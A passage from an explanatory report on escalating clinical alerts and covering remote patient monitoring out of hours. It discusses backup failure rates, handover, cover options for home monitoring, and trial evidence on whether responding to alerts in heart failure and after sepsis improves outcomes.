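| 02:30 | Nobody who can prescribe has taken the case | The consultant on call, by phone |

The deadlines at 02:20 and 02:30 matter if the patient's nurse accepts the alert at 02:01 and then cannot reach the registrar. Escalation would stop at 02:01 if it depended only on acceptance, but here it continues until somebody has examined the patient and somebody can prescribe.

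The time limits have to fit the illness. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, software reminded the patient's nurse after 15 minutes and alerted the senior ward nurse after 30. On that schedule, half of the surgical patient's hour could pass before a second person was alerted. The software sent alerts only to nurses, never to a doctor.

Shorter limits are realistic if staff can accept an alert on a phone or computer. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, analysed 53,639 dangerous laboratory results at a Chinese hospital. Staff acknowledged half of them within 35 seconds and three-quarters within 96 seconds. The researchers recommend that each unit have a protocol for escalation, but they did not test one. A nurse who is washing a patient may need longer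 than one at a screen. If the limit is too short, the nurse in charge will get many alerts that the first nurse was about to accept.

One person at a time should be responsible for each alert. In Nottingham, the system copies urgent requests to the medical registrar to give them an overview of where the risks are (HSJ). Copying people in is useful for information, but if a message goes to three people without naming the one who must act, each can reasonably assume that another has gone to the patient.

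The consultant is last in the chain and cannot pass the alert on. They can send another doctor, give instructions by phone or drive in, but the alert stays in their name until somebody closes it. The consultant therefore needs a phone loud enough to wake them and authority over the staff lower in the chain. A shared inbox or "the surgical team" would not work as the last step, because no particular person would have to answer.

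### Why do backups fail together?

If the first responder and the backup each miss 10% of alerts, and their failures are independent, both will miss 1% of alerts (10% of 10%). On a hospital ward, their failures are rarely independent, because an emergency that occupies one person often occupies the other too.

Suppose instead that each misses 60% of alerts on the busiest tenth of nights and 4.4% on the rest. Each still misses about 10% overall:

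0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.044 ≈ 0.10

On any given night the two failures are independent, so the share that both miss is:

0.1 × 0.60² + 0.9 × 0.044² ≈ 0.038

Both people fail to respond 3.8% of the time, nearly four times the rate if their failures were independent, and about 95% of these failures happen on the busiest nights. Those nights probably also bring more alerts. If each brings twice as many as other nights do, both people miss about 6.7% of all alerts.

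Adding a third person who is busy on the same nights reduces the 3.8% only to about 2.2%, whereas adding one who misses 10% of alerts regardless of how busy the hospital is would reduce it to about 0.4%. A backup with different work is therefore better than more people from the same ward. A remote nurse or a consultant at home is less likely to be at the same cardiac arrest as the registrar and the response team.

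Five people can also all miss an alert if their phones depend on the same wireless network and it fails, as the nurses with the silent pagers in Pennsylvania found. The consultant's call should go through a different network from the ward's messages.

### Rotas, handover and downtime

A hospital can address alerts to a named person or to a role. Naming a person makes it clear who is responsible, but if two doctors swap shifts and nobody changes the rota, the alert goes to the wrong one. An alert sent to a role, such as "surgical registrar on call", still reaches the right doctor after a swap, provided someone is carrying the phone for that role. The safest arrangement is to send alerts to the role and require whoever starts the shift to sign in to it by name. If nobody has signed in within ten minutes of the start of the shift, the software should notify the coordinator and send alerts to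 the next person until someone does.

At Guy's and St Thomas', each night team has a "baton" bleeper that the outgoing team must hand to the incoming one in person, so the two have to meet. Shifts overlap by 30 minutes to allow this. Specialist teams stay until 21:00 to finish routine work, and each sends someone to the 20:30 handover to report which patients will need attention overnight.

Staff also need to know how to contact the person in each role. The Spanish survey found 56 different emergency numbers, and only one hospital used 2222, the number recommended across Europe. A nurse who has just moved from another hospital may dial that hospital's number in an emergency.

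Shift changes need particular care because an alert can easily get lost if the outgoing nurse thinks she has mentioned it and the incoming nurse thinks it has been dealt with. In Ottawa, the odds of death were highest for calls between 23:00 and midnight and between 06:00 and 07:00. Fernando and colleagues link this to changes of ward nursing staff, but they did not test that explanation.

The handover should therefore include a list of every open alert, with the patient, the time, what staff have done and what is still due. The outgoing responder stays responsible for each alert until the incoming one accepts it by name. The list must also show silenced alerts, because if the surgical patient's first alert has blocked new ones until 08:00, a nurse who starts at 07:30 will not get another before then. Electronic records make this list easier to produce. *The Impact of an Electronic Patient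 Bedside Observation and Handover System* describes how Nottingham's staff can see live patient data from anywhere in the hospital group.

The drawback is that one failure can remove the alerts, the rota and the handover list together. A hospital needs to decide in advance who declares the system down at 03:00, since the IT department may also be on call from home. Once it is declared down, ward nurses can work out scores by hand and phone high ones to the coordinator, who uses a paper rota printed at the start of the shift. When the system comes back, somebody has to enter the missing readings and check for patients whose alerts never went out.

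### Testing the chain

The most direct way to test out-of-hours cover is an unannounced drill. The hospital sends an alert clearly labelled as a test, for example at 03:00 on a Sunday, and records who accepts it and when. In some drills, the first person should be secretly told not to answer, so that the drill tests the backups. Others can start with a deliberately wrong rota entry or a disconnected phone. The coordinator must be able to cancel a drill if it would take staff away from a real emergency.

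Drills are more likely to reveal a double failure if they are held on busy nights. With the two responders from the earlier example, five drills on randomly chosen nights would have less than a 20% chance of revealing one, compared with about 89% for five drills on separate nights among the busiest tenth. Interruptions are also most disruptive on those nights, so most drills should only require a responder to accept the alert, with an occasional full drill in which somebody walks to the bedside.

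Real alerts provide far more data, but an average can hide delays at night. In the Chinese hospital, staff took more than 15 minutes to acknowledge 5.4% of dangerous results, but He and colleagues do not break this figure down by hour. If one result in ten came at night, a hospital would get the same 5.4% if staff acknowledged 3% of daytime results and 27% of night-time results late. Hospitals should therefore plot the share of late acknowledgements for each hour of the day, separately for weekdays and weekends.

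Alerts that nobody acknowledged have to count as late. The Chinese study included only records with complete times, so it would have left out any result that staff never acknowledged. If a hospital does the same, its average acknowledgement time could look better because the alerts staff never acknowledged are missing from it.

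## Who watches patients at home when the monitoring service is closed?

Usually nobody watches patients at home when the monitoring service is closed. Patients can report symptoms on their phones at midnight, and implanted heart devices send data at weekends, but most of the staff who read these messages work office hours. According to the California Telehealth Resource Center's *Remote Patient Monitoring Toolkit* (2026), few practices can respond to home readings in near-real time, and clinics commonly tell patients to allow several business days for a reply about an abnormal reading. Even a poorly staffed ward has a nurse nearby at night, but patients at home often have to recognise danger and find help themselves. There is very little evidence on how many manage to do both.

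### A cancer service in Leicester

*Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* (Mohamed Azhar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a phone app called OncsCare at Leicester's hospitals. Over ten weeks in the summer of 2025, 32 people on chemotherapy or other cancer drugs used it once a day to report their temperature and symptoms such as breathlessness, pain and vomiting. The app rated each report green, amber or red. A red report immediately put an alert on a dashboard, which staff watched from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

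Patients got a fairly quick answer during opening hours. The median time to a first response was 47 minutes for 69 red alerts, and staff reviewed 66 of them on the same day. The longest reported wait was six hours, but any alert that arrived before 17:00 and was answered within six hours would have been answered the same day. The reported times for the other three therefore presumably leave out the hours when the service was closed overnight, and so understate how long the patients waited.

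The other 65 red alerts, 48.5% of the total, came when nobody was watching the dashboard. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy enters a high temperature at 19:00 on a Friday and this triggers a red alert. Nobody is due to check the dashboard until 09:00 on Monday, 62 hours later.

The true share of dangerous illness that starts out of hours may be higher than 48.5%. Red alerts were more than three times as frequent per hour during staffed hours, probably because people tended to fill in the questionnaire then, rather than because they tended to fall ill then. Someone who reports feeling well in the morning and develops a fever in the evening may send no alert until the next day. Two patients had a green result but sought urgent care themselves and went to hospital later the same day, one with severe abdominal pain and the other with a fever and a low white cell count.

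With a red result, the app displayed an instruction to contact the cancer helpline urgently, or to go to the emergency department if the patient felt unwell. Nurses answer the helpline day and night, in two 12-hour shifts. The patient who had a fever on Friday could therefore reach a specialist nurse within minutes, but only if she read the message, took it seriously and phoned.

The researchers set out to measure what patients did out of hours but report no figures. They say the helpline and emergency services managed the 65 alerts, but also that they could not assess whether the app affected how patients sought help at those times. They checked every participant's visits to the assessment unit and emergency department, and every unplanned admission, and found no harm from a missed or delayed alert. This is mildly reassuring, but 32 patients are too few to reveal an uncommon failure, and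 the check would have missed anyone who ignored a red message and suffered at home. The lead author also developed the app.

It is also unclear how many patients the 65 alerts concerned. Three patients had ten or more red alerts each, and the published distribution implies that these three produced at least 56 of the 134. Staff grouped the amber and red alerts into 62 episodes of illness and decided that 38 needed no action. Patients who have many alerts may get used to them, much as nurses do, and may stop phoning out of hours if they are repeatedly told that nothing needs doing. The evaluation did not ask patients about this.

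Cover during closed hours may be weaker for amber results than for red ones. The app advised patients with amber results to keep an eye on their symptoms while they waited for a review, and staff reviewed amber alerts twice a day. If the same advice appeared on a Friday evening, the patient would have waited until Monday for a review. Mohamed Azhar and colleagues do not mention different wording for closed hours or say how many of the 228 amber alerts came during them.

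Leicester could fix much of this with little extra work by sending out-of-hours red alerts to the helpline nurse, who would phone the patient. There were only 6.5 such alerts a week, and the helpline took about 107 calls a week before the app was introduced. Even if every alert led to an extra call, the helpline's workload would rise by only about 6%. With ten times as many patients it would rise by about 60%, so a larger service would need to group repeated alerts or pay for more nurses.

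### What virtual wards and heart device clinics have to provide

Virtual wards, which replace a hospital stay, have longer hours. NHS England's *Virtual wards operational framework* (August 2024), the current guidance for England, requires staffing from at least 08:00 to 20:00, seven days a week. With those minimum hours, a ward is staffed for half the week and its longest gap is 12 hours, compared with 64 on an ordinary weekend in Leicester.

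Each virtual ward makes local arrangements for the night. Many rely on out-of-hours family doctors, community nurses, urgent community response teams or NHS 111, the national phone line for urgent medical advice. The ward must tell patients and carers whom to contact if symptoms get worse, and it must have procedures for managing deterioration at any hour. But the guidance does not require anyone to check home readings overnight. A virtual ward can apparently meet the standard with nobody at its dashboard from 20:00 to 08:00, as long as patients who ask for help can get it.

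The Leicester service is not a virtual ward, because NHS England's definition excludes remote monitoring on its own. Its patients were well enough to live at home anyway, which is a reasonable argument for shorter monitoring hours, although chemotherapy can make someone dangerously ill within a day.

Heart device clinics mostly keep office hours too. Ferrick, Raj and colleagues (2023) set the clinics' standard of responding to red alerts within one business day in *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS Expert Consensus Statement on Practical Management of the Remote Device*. They rate it as expert opinion because nobody has directly compared patients' outcomes at different response times or studied whether answering alerts out of hours helps.

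The recommended staffing could not support round-the-clock cover. Ferrick and colleagues suggest at least three full-time staff for every 1,000 patients, and they reach this number in steps:

1. Reading the data and seeing patients in clinic takes an estimated 53.5 hours a week in Europe and 64.2 in the United States, or about 1.3 and 1.6 full-time posts.
2. Implanted loop recorders, which only record the heart's rhythm, create much more work per patient than pacemakers. If their share of devices rose from about 16% to 30%, the clinic would need 2.3 posts.
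3. Other tasks, staff leave and possible weekend work bring the total to three.

Three people are too few to keep one on duty all week, which takes five or six. Some clinics also struggle in the daytime. In *Barriers and Enablers to Routine Clinical Implementation of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device*, an Australian interview study, physiologists said there were too few of them and that some alerts did not get timely attention.

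The newest national guidance, the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), also relies largely on expert opinion for how clinics should organise their work. But it gives a good reason to monitor patients even with limited hours, because a weekend's delay is short compared with the wait for the next appointment. In a trial it cites, the median delay in dealing with heart rhythm problems was one day with daily monitoring and 35.5 days with ordinary clinic visits.

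A weekend's delay is still risky for some red alerts. One kind means that a defibrillator's treatment for a lethal heart rhythm is switched off. The patient feels well, so advice to seek help for symptoms is useless. Some devices beep or vibrate to warn the patient, which helps if the patient notices and knows what the signal means.

Checking briefly for alerts once a day at weekends and on holidays reduces the longest wait from nearly three days to about one, without anyone working nights. Staff at Mayo Clinic Arizona do this, according to a supervisor there in *After-Hours Red Alert Notification* (Tucker, 2024), an online discussion among device clinic staff.

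### Four ways to cover the closed hours

A service that cannot watch its own dashboard at night has four main options, which differ most in how much the patient has to do.

| Arrangement | What the patient has to do | Whom it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| No cover, with advice on when to seek help | Recognise an emergency and go to hospital or call an ambulance | People who are confused, alone or too ill to act |
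| A general urgent-care line | Phone, then explain the illness and treatment | People who do not speak the language or cannot manage a phone call |
| A contracted overnight nurse | Answer the nurse's call | People who do not hear the phone or cannot answer it |
| A doctor paged for selected readings | Take the reading and make sure it is sent | People who take no reading, or whose problem is not on the list |

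#### No cover, with safety-netting

Safety-netting means telling patients what to watch for and whom to contact when nobody is monitoring them. Duke Health, for example, opens its *Remote Patient Health Monitoring FAQs* by telling patients that staff look at home readings only from 08:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, excluding holidays. It tells anyone with an emergency or an immediate concern to go to the nearest emergency department or call 911.

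This notice costs almost nothing and states the hours accurately, but it leaves patients to decide what counts as an emergency without listing which readings are dangerous. Leicester's message is more useful because it appears when a patient submits an abnormal report and gives a specific service to call.

Both depend on the patient being able to act. Infection and low oxygen can cause confusion, so some people lose the ability to follow the advice just when they need it. A relative may help, but The Conversation points out that many patients' partners are elderly and only just managing to look after themselves.

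The Leicester results don't show how such people would cope, because the service required a smartphone or tablet and consent in English, and excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent. The median age was 55, and 29 of the 32 patients used the app without help. Even if these patients had made a phone call after every one of the 65 out-of-hours alerts, an 80-year-old with dementia might not have done so.

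#### A general urgent-care line

With a phone line such as NHS 111, patients only have to decide whether they are worried enough to call, and the person who answers can judge how urgent the problem is. But that person may never have heard of the monitoring service and may not be able to see the readings. Patients on chemotherapy have to mention their treatment, because a fever that would be minor in most people can be an emergency for them.

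NHS England asks virtual wards to make clear what help each out-of-hours service can give. A ward could also give patients a short card listing the diagnosis, the treatment and the readings that should concern someone who doesn't know the patient. The card would make it easier for a neighbour or paid carer to phone an out-of-hours service, and for a patient with limited English to start the call, though many of these patients would still need an interpreter to join.

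#### A contracted overnight nurse

A contracted nurse receives the alert and phones the patient, so the patient does not have to call first. The Sanger Heart & Vascular Institute in North Carolina has a similar arrangement for heart devices. Tucker, who manages its device clinic nurses, writes that red alerts go to an after-hours answering service, which follows a protocol for notifying company representatives, on-call heart rhythm doctors and other senior clinicians. In Australia and New Zealand, device manufacturers monitor alerts all year round, according to *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, although this may not include nights.

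A small service could not justify its own night nurse. Leicester's dashboard was unwatched for 128 hours a week. Covering those hours would take more than four full-time nurses, who would get about one red alert for every 20 hours on duty. A nurse shared among many services costs each of them less, but knows none of the patients and needs access to their records and to someone who can prescribe or visit.

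The nurse also needs a plan for a patient who does not answer. The patient may be asleep or may have collapsed. The nurse could try again after five minutes, phone a named relative or neighbour, and then send an ambulance if the reading was dangerous enough. If the patient lives alone and has nobody to name, she may have to send the ambulance sooner. These rules have to be in the contract, because a nurse who can only leave a voicemail adds little protection.

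#### Paging a doctor for selected readings

UVA Children's in Virginia began its home monitoring with newborns who had complex heart disease. To limit night work, the team decided for each kind of reading whether it justified waking a doctor, Davis explains in *UVA Children’s Improves Patient Outcomes With First-Of-Its-Kind Home Monitoring Platform*. A very low oxygen level entered in the middle of the night pages the doctor at once, but a mistake in a feeding record does not.

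The design also makes errors less likely. Bluetooth sends vital signs automatically where possible, the software queries entries that do not make sense, and parents never have to interpret a reading. The text is written for a reading age of eight or nine, and the hospital lends iPads to families without a suitable device. However, simple English does not help parents who read only another language, and parents cannot enter data while they are asleep.

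The same health system does not offer this to adults with heart devices. A nurse from its device clinic writes in Tucker's discussion that nobody there monitors alerts at night or at weekends, and patients phone the on-call heart doctor if the device sounds an alarm. The difference can be defended because a baby with very low oxygen may need help within minutes and has a parent who can respond to the doctor's call. Most device alerts are less urgent, but an alert that a defibrillator is switched off would be a good candidate for similar out-of-hours cover.

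A service can combine these arrangements. Leicester might page a doctor about a fever during chemotherapy, have the helpline nurse phone about other red results, and give everyone advice for problems the app does not cover. If patients are confused or alone, somebody from the service has to phone them first, because relying on them to call is likely to leave some without help.

This will soon matter for many more people in England. In November 2026 the government announced dedicated care teams for over half a million frail and vulnerable people, including people with dementia, by April 2027. News Anyway's *Over half a million frail patients in England to get dedicated care* (2026) reports that the plans include remote monitoring where appropriate. They also include a single phone number that patients can call at any hour, but only "in time", and the government has set no date. If monitoring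 starts before the phone line, the patients least able to seek help themselves will depend on existing urgent services at night.

### Do patients think someone is always watching?

There is no good measurement of how many patients wrongly believe that someone is watching them when the monitoring service is closed. The available evidence shows that people find monitoring reassuring and that services encourage them to feel that way.

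In Leicester, 20 of the 32 patients answered a survey, and 17 of them described feeling reassured. One mentioned "the thought of someone monitoring your symptoms", and another liked knowing that someone was checking. Nobody looked at the dashboard at night or at weekends, but these patients may have known that and been glad of the weekday checks. The survey covered ease of use, reassurance, effects on care and future use, and was not designed to test whether patients knew the hours.

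Official descriptions of monitoring can leave its hours unclear. NHS England's *A guide to setting up technology-enabled virtual wards* lists as a benefit the reassurance patients get from knowing that their clinical team is monitoring them, but does not mention there that monitoring may run only from 08:00 to 20:00. A patient who isn't told the hours could reasonably conclude at midnight that a dangerous reading would prompt a phone call, and that no call means no danger. Monitoring could then delay treatment, because without it the patient might have phoned for help.

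Professional bodies clearly worry that patients will mistake monitoring for an emergency service, and heart device clinics should already be telling patients that it is not one. The California Telehealth Resource Center wants the same message on patient portals and in leaflets, recorded phone messages and call-centre scripts. Before the Leicester service started, three patients and two carers told its developers that they wanted clear instructions on when to bypass the app, and openness about how the monitoring worked. None of this shows how often patients make this mistake, or whether the warnings correct it.

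A nurse could easily find out what patients expect by asking each of them at enrolment, and again a month later, "If you send a red result at ten tonight, who will see it, and when?" Anyone who answers "the nurse, straight away" needs a better explanation or a service with longer hours. The service should also record what happens after every out-of-hours red alert, including whether the patient phoned and how long it took. *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway* (Awan and Raza, 2026) recommends including similar figures in reports on children with heart devices, such as the time from alert to review and to contact with the family. In Leicester, a phone call the next working day to each patient who had sent one of the 65 alerts would have answered the question the evaluation had to leave open.

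## Do patients monitored at home do better when someone responds to alerts?

Responding to alerts does not reliably help patients monitored at home. Of six randomised trials that gave someone the job of responding, two found fewer deaths and four found no overall benefit. The treatment that followed and the patients who took part probably explain this difference more than the speed of the response does.

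Five of the six trials involved heart failure, in which the heart cannot keep up with the body's needs and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. This often takes days or weeks, which in theory leaves time to increase the patient's diuretics (drugs that make the kidneys remove more fluid) and avoid a hospital stay.

### Four days of extra diuretics

*Risk-Based Nurse-Managed Personalized Heart Failure Interventions* (Butler, Kahwash and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of ALLEVIATE-HF, a trial of 711 people at 52 US sites. Each had a small monitor under the skin that tracked heart rhythm, breathing rate, activity and signs of fluid build-up, and software combined the readings into a risk score. The trial randomly assigned 357 patients to a programme that responded to high scores and 354 to standard care.

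Kahwash, Zile and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Intervention Strategy Based on a Risk Score Generated From Subcutaneous Insertable*, describe how the programme worked in an earlier, smaller phase:

1. The patient's doctor prescribed a temporary diuretic increase in advance, such as double the usual dose.
2. When the score crossed a threshold, an alert went to a central team of heart failure nurses at Medtronic, which makes the monitor and funded the trial.
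3. A nurse checked for reasons not to give the extra drug.
4. If there were none, the patient took the higher dose for four days, even if they felt well.
5. If the score was still high 14 days later, the patient could take another course, up to three in 90 days.

Only three of the 931 courses of extra diuretics led to a serious side effect, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF*.

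Patients in the programme did no better than those receiving standard care. The researchers compared pairs of patients, one from each group, first on cardiovascular deaths, then on heart failure events, and then on symptoms and walking distance. Programme patients won 79 comparisons for every 100 that standard care patients won (win ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01). Programme patients had started with slightly better symptom scores, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the groups were almost equal (win ratio 1.02).

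Sensible Medicine's *Good Ideas Need to Pass Muster in the RCT* points out that cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events were more common among the programme's patients than among the others (133 against 93). The hazard ratio was 1.43, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.15, so the excess may be due to chance. It may also partly reflect a difference at the start, when 24% of the programme's patients had already had a heart attack, compared with 16% of the others. Still, the interval almost rules out a useful reduction in these events. Butler and colleagues call the programme safe, but their safety measure counted only serious side effects of the treatment, so it does not rule out harm from the programme as a whole.

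One explanation is that most patients did not get the treatment in time. Only 31% of first high-risk alerts led to extra diuretics within 14 days. In the programme group, 80 deaths or heart failure events followed an alert, and in about 66 of them (83%) the patient had not had a course of extra diuretics within 14 days.

The nurses most often held back with these patients because a doctor had recently changed their heart failure drugs, or because another illness complicated their case. In the first phase, a recent drug change suspended the programme for 14 days, and a fever, low blood pressure or recent hospital stay suspended it for seven. These precautions are sensible because someone with pneumonia also breathes fast and moves less, and treating them with diuretics would delay the right treatment.

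Butler and colleagues suggest that the approach may have been too conservative. They may be right, but the figures do not show that the missing courses would have prevented the events. Patients whose drugs had just changed were already getting some treatment, even if the trial counted them as untreated. Patients with another illness were probably more likely to end up in hospital whatever the nurses did.

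The missing courses would also have had to be very effective. If the 80 events are among the 133, treating all 66 untreated cases would have had to prevent 40 of them (61%) just to bring the programme level with standard care. The required effect would be smaller if chance explained part of the excess, but still large for a four-day course of tablets.

There were already signs of this problem in the first phase. Of 17 heart failure events with a high score in the month before, 13 happened to patients who had taken no extra diuretics in the previous 60 days. The alerts had begun an average of 166 days before the events. Even three four-day courses in 90 days add up to only 12 days of treatment, which is little for a risk that lasts more than five months.

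Sensible Medicine argues that the reasons for the failure do not matter and that nobody should spend money on the monitor for this purpose. That is reasonable advice for a health system deciding what to buy now, but anyone planning another trial needs to know whether to change the treatment, the timing or the choice of patients.

### A stronger team after serious infection

A team with more authority might help patients more than nurses who are allowed to give only one treatment. In *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis*, Yende, Talisa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,286 adults who had gone home from 19 hospitals in western Pennsylvania after sepsis or a lung infection, including COVID-19. Patients in the monitored groups were supposed to answer questions on a phone or other device twice a week, and worrying answers triggered a medium or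 high alert.

For some patients, the alerts went to a standard team of four nurses, who coordinated care with the patients' own doctors. For others, they went to an "enhanced" team of two different nurses and two nurse practitioners. The nurse practitioners could diagnose illness, order tests and start treatment under an agreement with a doctor. They had expertise in palliative care and access to social workers. The enhanced team was supposed to see patients by video in their first week at home, review their medicines and discuss their wishes for future care.

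Neither team increased the time patients spent alive and at home over 90 days. About 41% of patients under the standard team returned to hospital at least once, compared with 37% under the enhanced team and 38% with usual care. For the main outcome, the enhanced team's odds ratio was 0.99 (95% credible interval 0.77 to 1.28), where a ratio above 1 would favour monitoring.

This is evidence that a stronger team is not enough. The nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts, so unanswered alerts cannot explain the result. Unlike the standard nurses, the enhanced team could also treat patients itself.

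But many patients got little of the enhanced care. Critical Care Reviews reports that the team tried to arrange a virtual visit for 234 of 328 patients, completed 139 visits and reviewed the medicines of 100 patients. Across all the monitored groups, only about 60% of patients enrolled in the monitoring, and patients answered 56% of the questionnaires. The researchers interviewed 84 patients. Those who had triggered an alert said they were mostly referred to primary care or the emergency department, with some advice about symptoms, so the nurse practitioner's power to prescribe may have made little difference.

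The monitoring was also fairly limited. Patients received questions twice a week, which left gaps of three or four days, long enough for an infection to become dangerous, and nobody measured vital signs or visited patients at home. Usual care was good. It included a phone call in the first week, and 79% of usual-care patients in the main insurance plan saw a primary care clinician within 30 days. A team that examined most of its patients and treated them at home might still help, especially where ordinary follow-up is worse.

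Among patients aged 65 or over, those who were monitored did worse than those with usual care. With usual care, 29.7% went back into hospital, compared with 47.9% under the standard team and 38.6% under the enhanced team. Both monitored groups also spent less time alive and at home. Younger patients showed a trend in the opposite direction. The researchers had planned to compare age groups, which makes the finding more credible than one from an unplanned comparison, but it still needs to be replicated.

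Yende and colleagues suggest that alerts may have led staff to send older patients back to hospital. Some of those patients may have needed to go, but others may have been sent only as a precaution because a remote nurse could not examine them. The same may have happened in DOT-HF, an earlier trial of implanted heart devices in which alerts raised hospital admissions (hazard ratio 1.79), according to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*.

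### What happened when doctors got the alerts

In the German trial OptiLink HF, first presented in 2015, Drexler, Oswald and colleagues followed 1,002 people with new implanted defibrillators that could detect fluid in the chest (*Fluid status telemedicine alerts for heart failure*). For half of them, a rise in fluid triggered a text message straight to the responsible doctor, who was supposed to phone the patient within two working days.

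Over an average of 1.9 years, 45.0% of patients in the alert group died or went into hospital with a cardiovascular problem, compared with 48.1% of the other patients. The hazard ratio was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

The response to alerts failed at several points. Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) report in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* that 24% of the alerts never reached the doctors. Among later failures, the most common was a lack of appropriate treatment (32.8%), followed by no contact with the patient (12.4%) and contact after the deadline (10.8%). The American College of Cardiology's *Optimization of Heart Failure Management Using OptiVol Fluid Status Monitoring and CareLink* reports that doctors changed patients' medication in about 30% of cases.

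A later analysis suggests that the alerts helped when doctors responded appropriately. Wintrich, Pavlicek and colleagues (2021), in *Remote Monitoring With Appropriate Reaction to Alerts Was Associated With Improved Outcomes*, counted a response as appropriate if the doctor phoned within two working days, made the required follow-up contacts and started treatment for worsening heart failure. Of 1,365 alerts, 55.5% got an appropriate response. Of the 356 patients with at least one alert, 113 got an appropriate response every time. Appropriate responses were associated with a 39% lower risk of cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for heart failure than usual care (hazard ratio 0.61, confidence interval 0.39 to 0.95).

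However, these patients may have been healthier or easier to reach. To get an appropriate response every time, a patient had to answer the phone, keep in touch and accept treatment. Someone who does all this probably also takes their tablets and notices swollen ankles. Also, a patient who died or went into hospital before the doctor rang could not be counted as having had an appropriate response.

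The number of alerts creates another bias. If every alert had the same 55.5% chance of an appropriate response, a patient with one alert would have a 55.5% chance of a perfect record, but a patient with four, about the average, would have only a 9% chance (0.555 to the power of 4). The group with perfect records would therefore include many patients with few alerts, who were probably less ill to begin with. Wintrich and colleagues' result held after statistical adjustment, but it is hard to adjust for whether someone answers the phone.

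### Two trials that found fewer deaths

The best evidence that responding can help comes from another German trial, TIM-HF2 (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018, *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)*). The trial recruited 1,571 people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous year. Every day, patients in the monitored group sent a centre in Berlin their weight, blood pressure, heart tracing, oxygen level and a rating of their own health.

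Doctors led the centre day and night. They could change a patient's drugs, arrange an assessment by a local doctor or admit the patient to hospital. Software helped them deal with high-risk patients first, partly using the results of a blood test repeated every three months. Nurses phoned each patient monthly, and patients had a mobile phone for contacting the centre in an emergency.

Over about a year, monitored patients died at a rate of 7.9 per 100 patient-years, compared with 11.3 for usual care (hazard ratio 0.70, confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). If the effect is real, monitoring about 29 people for a year prevents one death. Monitored patients also lost fewer days to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays (17.8 a year, compared with 24.2), although that result was only just statistically significant.

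There are several reasons for caution:

- Patients and their doctors knew who had monitoring, which could have affected decisions about hospital admission, though it is less likely to have affected the count of deaths.
- The analysis left out 31 patients in the monitored group who never started their assigned care, but only two in the other group. If those 31 were sicker than average, their absence makes monitoring look better.
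- The trial excluded people with major depression, and those who took part may have been unusually motivated, as NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients* notes. It also expects the service to be expensive.
- The benefit was no longer detectable a year after monitoring stopped, according to *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure*. A health system might have to keep paying for as long as it wants the effect.

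TIM-HF2 also tested the whole service at once, so its results can't be used to work out how much the alerts contributed. The monthly calls may have mattered a good deal. In another German programme that Spethmann and colleagues describe, nurses phoned patients regularly for 18 months but no readings were sent automatically, and mortality was lower ten years later.

IN-TIME found an even larger effect with much less organisation. It covered 664 people with heart failure and an implanted defibrillator, half of whom had their daily device data monitored. After a year, 3.0% of the monitored patients had died, compared with 8.2% of the others, a difference of only about 17 deaths. Biotronik, which made the devices, funded the trial.

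In IN-TIME, a central unit in Leipzig checked the data and made sure that each hospital knew about important events. The hospitals decided what to do (*Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator*). The central unit may have made missed alerts less likely, as Kaiser's remote nurses do for hospital patients. But IN-TIME's result was unusual among similar trials. In *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, which combined eight trials with 6,329 patients, deaths were 10% lower with remote monitoring (confidence interval from 26% lower to 10% higher).

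### Slow response, weak treatment or the wrong patients?

| Trial | Who responded | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiLink HF | The patient's doctor, within two working days | Any treatment, at the doctor's discretion | No clear benefit |
| IN-TIME | The patient's hospital, with reminders from a central unit | Any treatment, with no fixed plan | Fewer deaths |
| TIM-HF | Doctors and nurses, day and night | Regular and emergency remote care | No benefit |
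| TIM-HF2 | Doctors and nurses, day and night | Change drugs, arrange an assessment or admit | Fewer deaths |
| ALLEVIATE-HF | Central nurses | Start a four-day diuretic course | No benefit |
| Yende and colleagues | Nurses, or nurses with nurse practitioners | Refer patients, or also diagnose and treat | No benefit, and more readmissions in older patients |

Slow response alone does little to explain why home monitoring failed to help patients in some trials. Like its successor TIM-HF2, TIM-HF had a centre with doctors and nurses available day and night. It followed 710 patients for a median of 26 months and found no effect on deaths (odds ratio 0.99), according to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*. In the infection trial, nurses answered nearly every alert, but results did not improve. In OptiLink HF, doctors were more likely to give too little treatment than to phone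 late.

Some evidence does favour responding quickly. *Decongestive treatment adjustments in heart failure patients remotely monitored* followed 229 people with implanted defibrillators and found that alerts ended after 28 days when doctors increased diuretics early, compared with 62 days when they did so late. But if those days were counted from the start of the alert, late treatment would almost guarantee a longer alert. The length of an alert also matters less to patients than staying alive and out of hospital.

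The choice of patients explains more of the difference between the trials' results. After TIM-HF failed to show an overall benefit, its researchers looked for patients who seemed to have benefited. These were mainly people with a recent hospital stay for heart failure and no major depression. Searches like this often turn up false leads, but the researchers tested the result in a new trial, TIM-HF2, and found fewer deaths among patients monitored by the same kind of centre.

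A patient at low risk has little to gain from any response. *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care in Patients* puts the risk of decompensation (a serious worsening of heart failure) in the next month at about 7%, even in the highest-risk group. If a nurse treated 100 patients in that group and prevented half of the cases, three or four patients would benefit.

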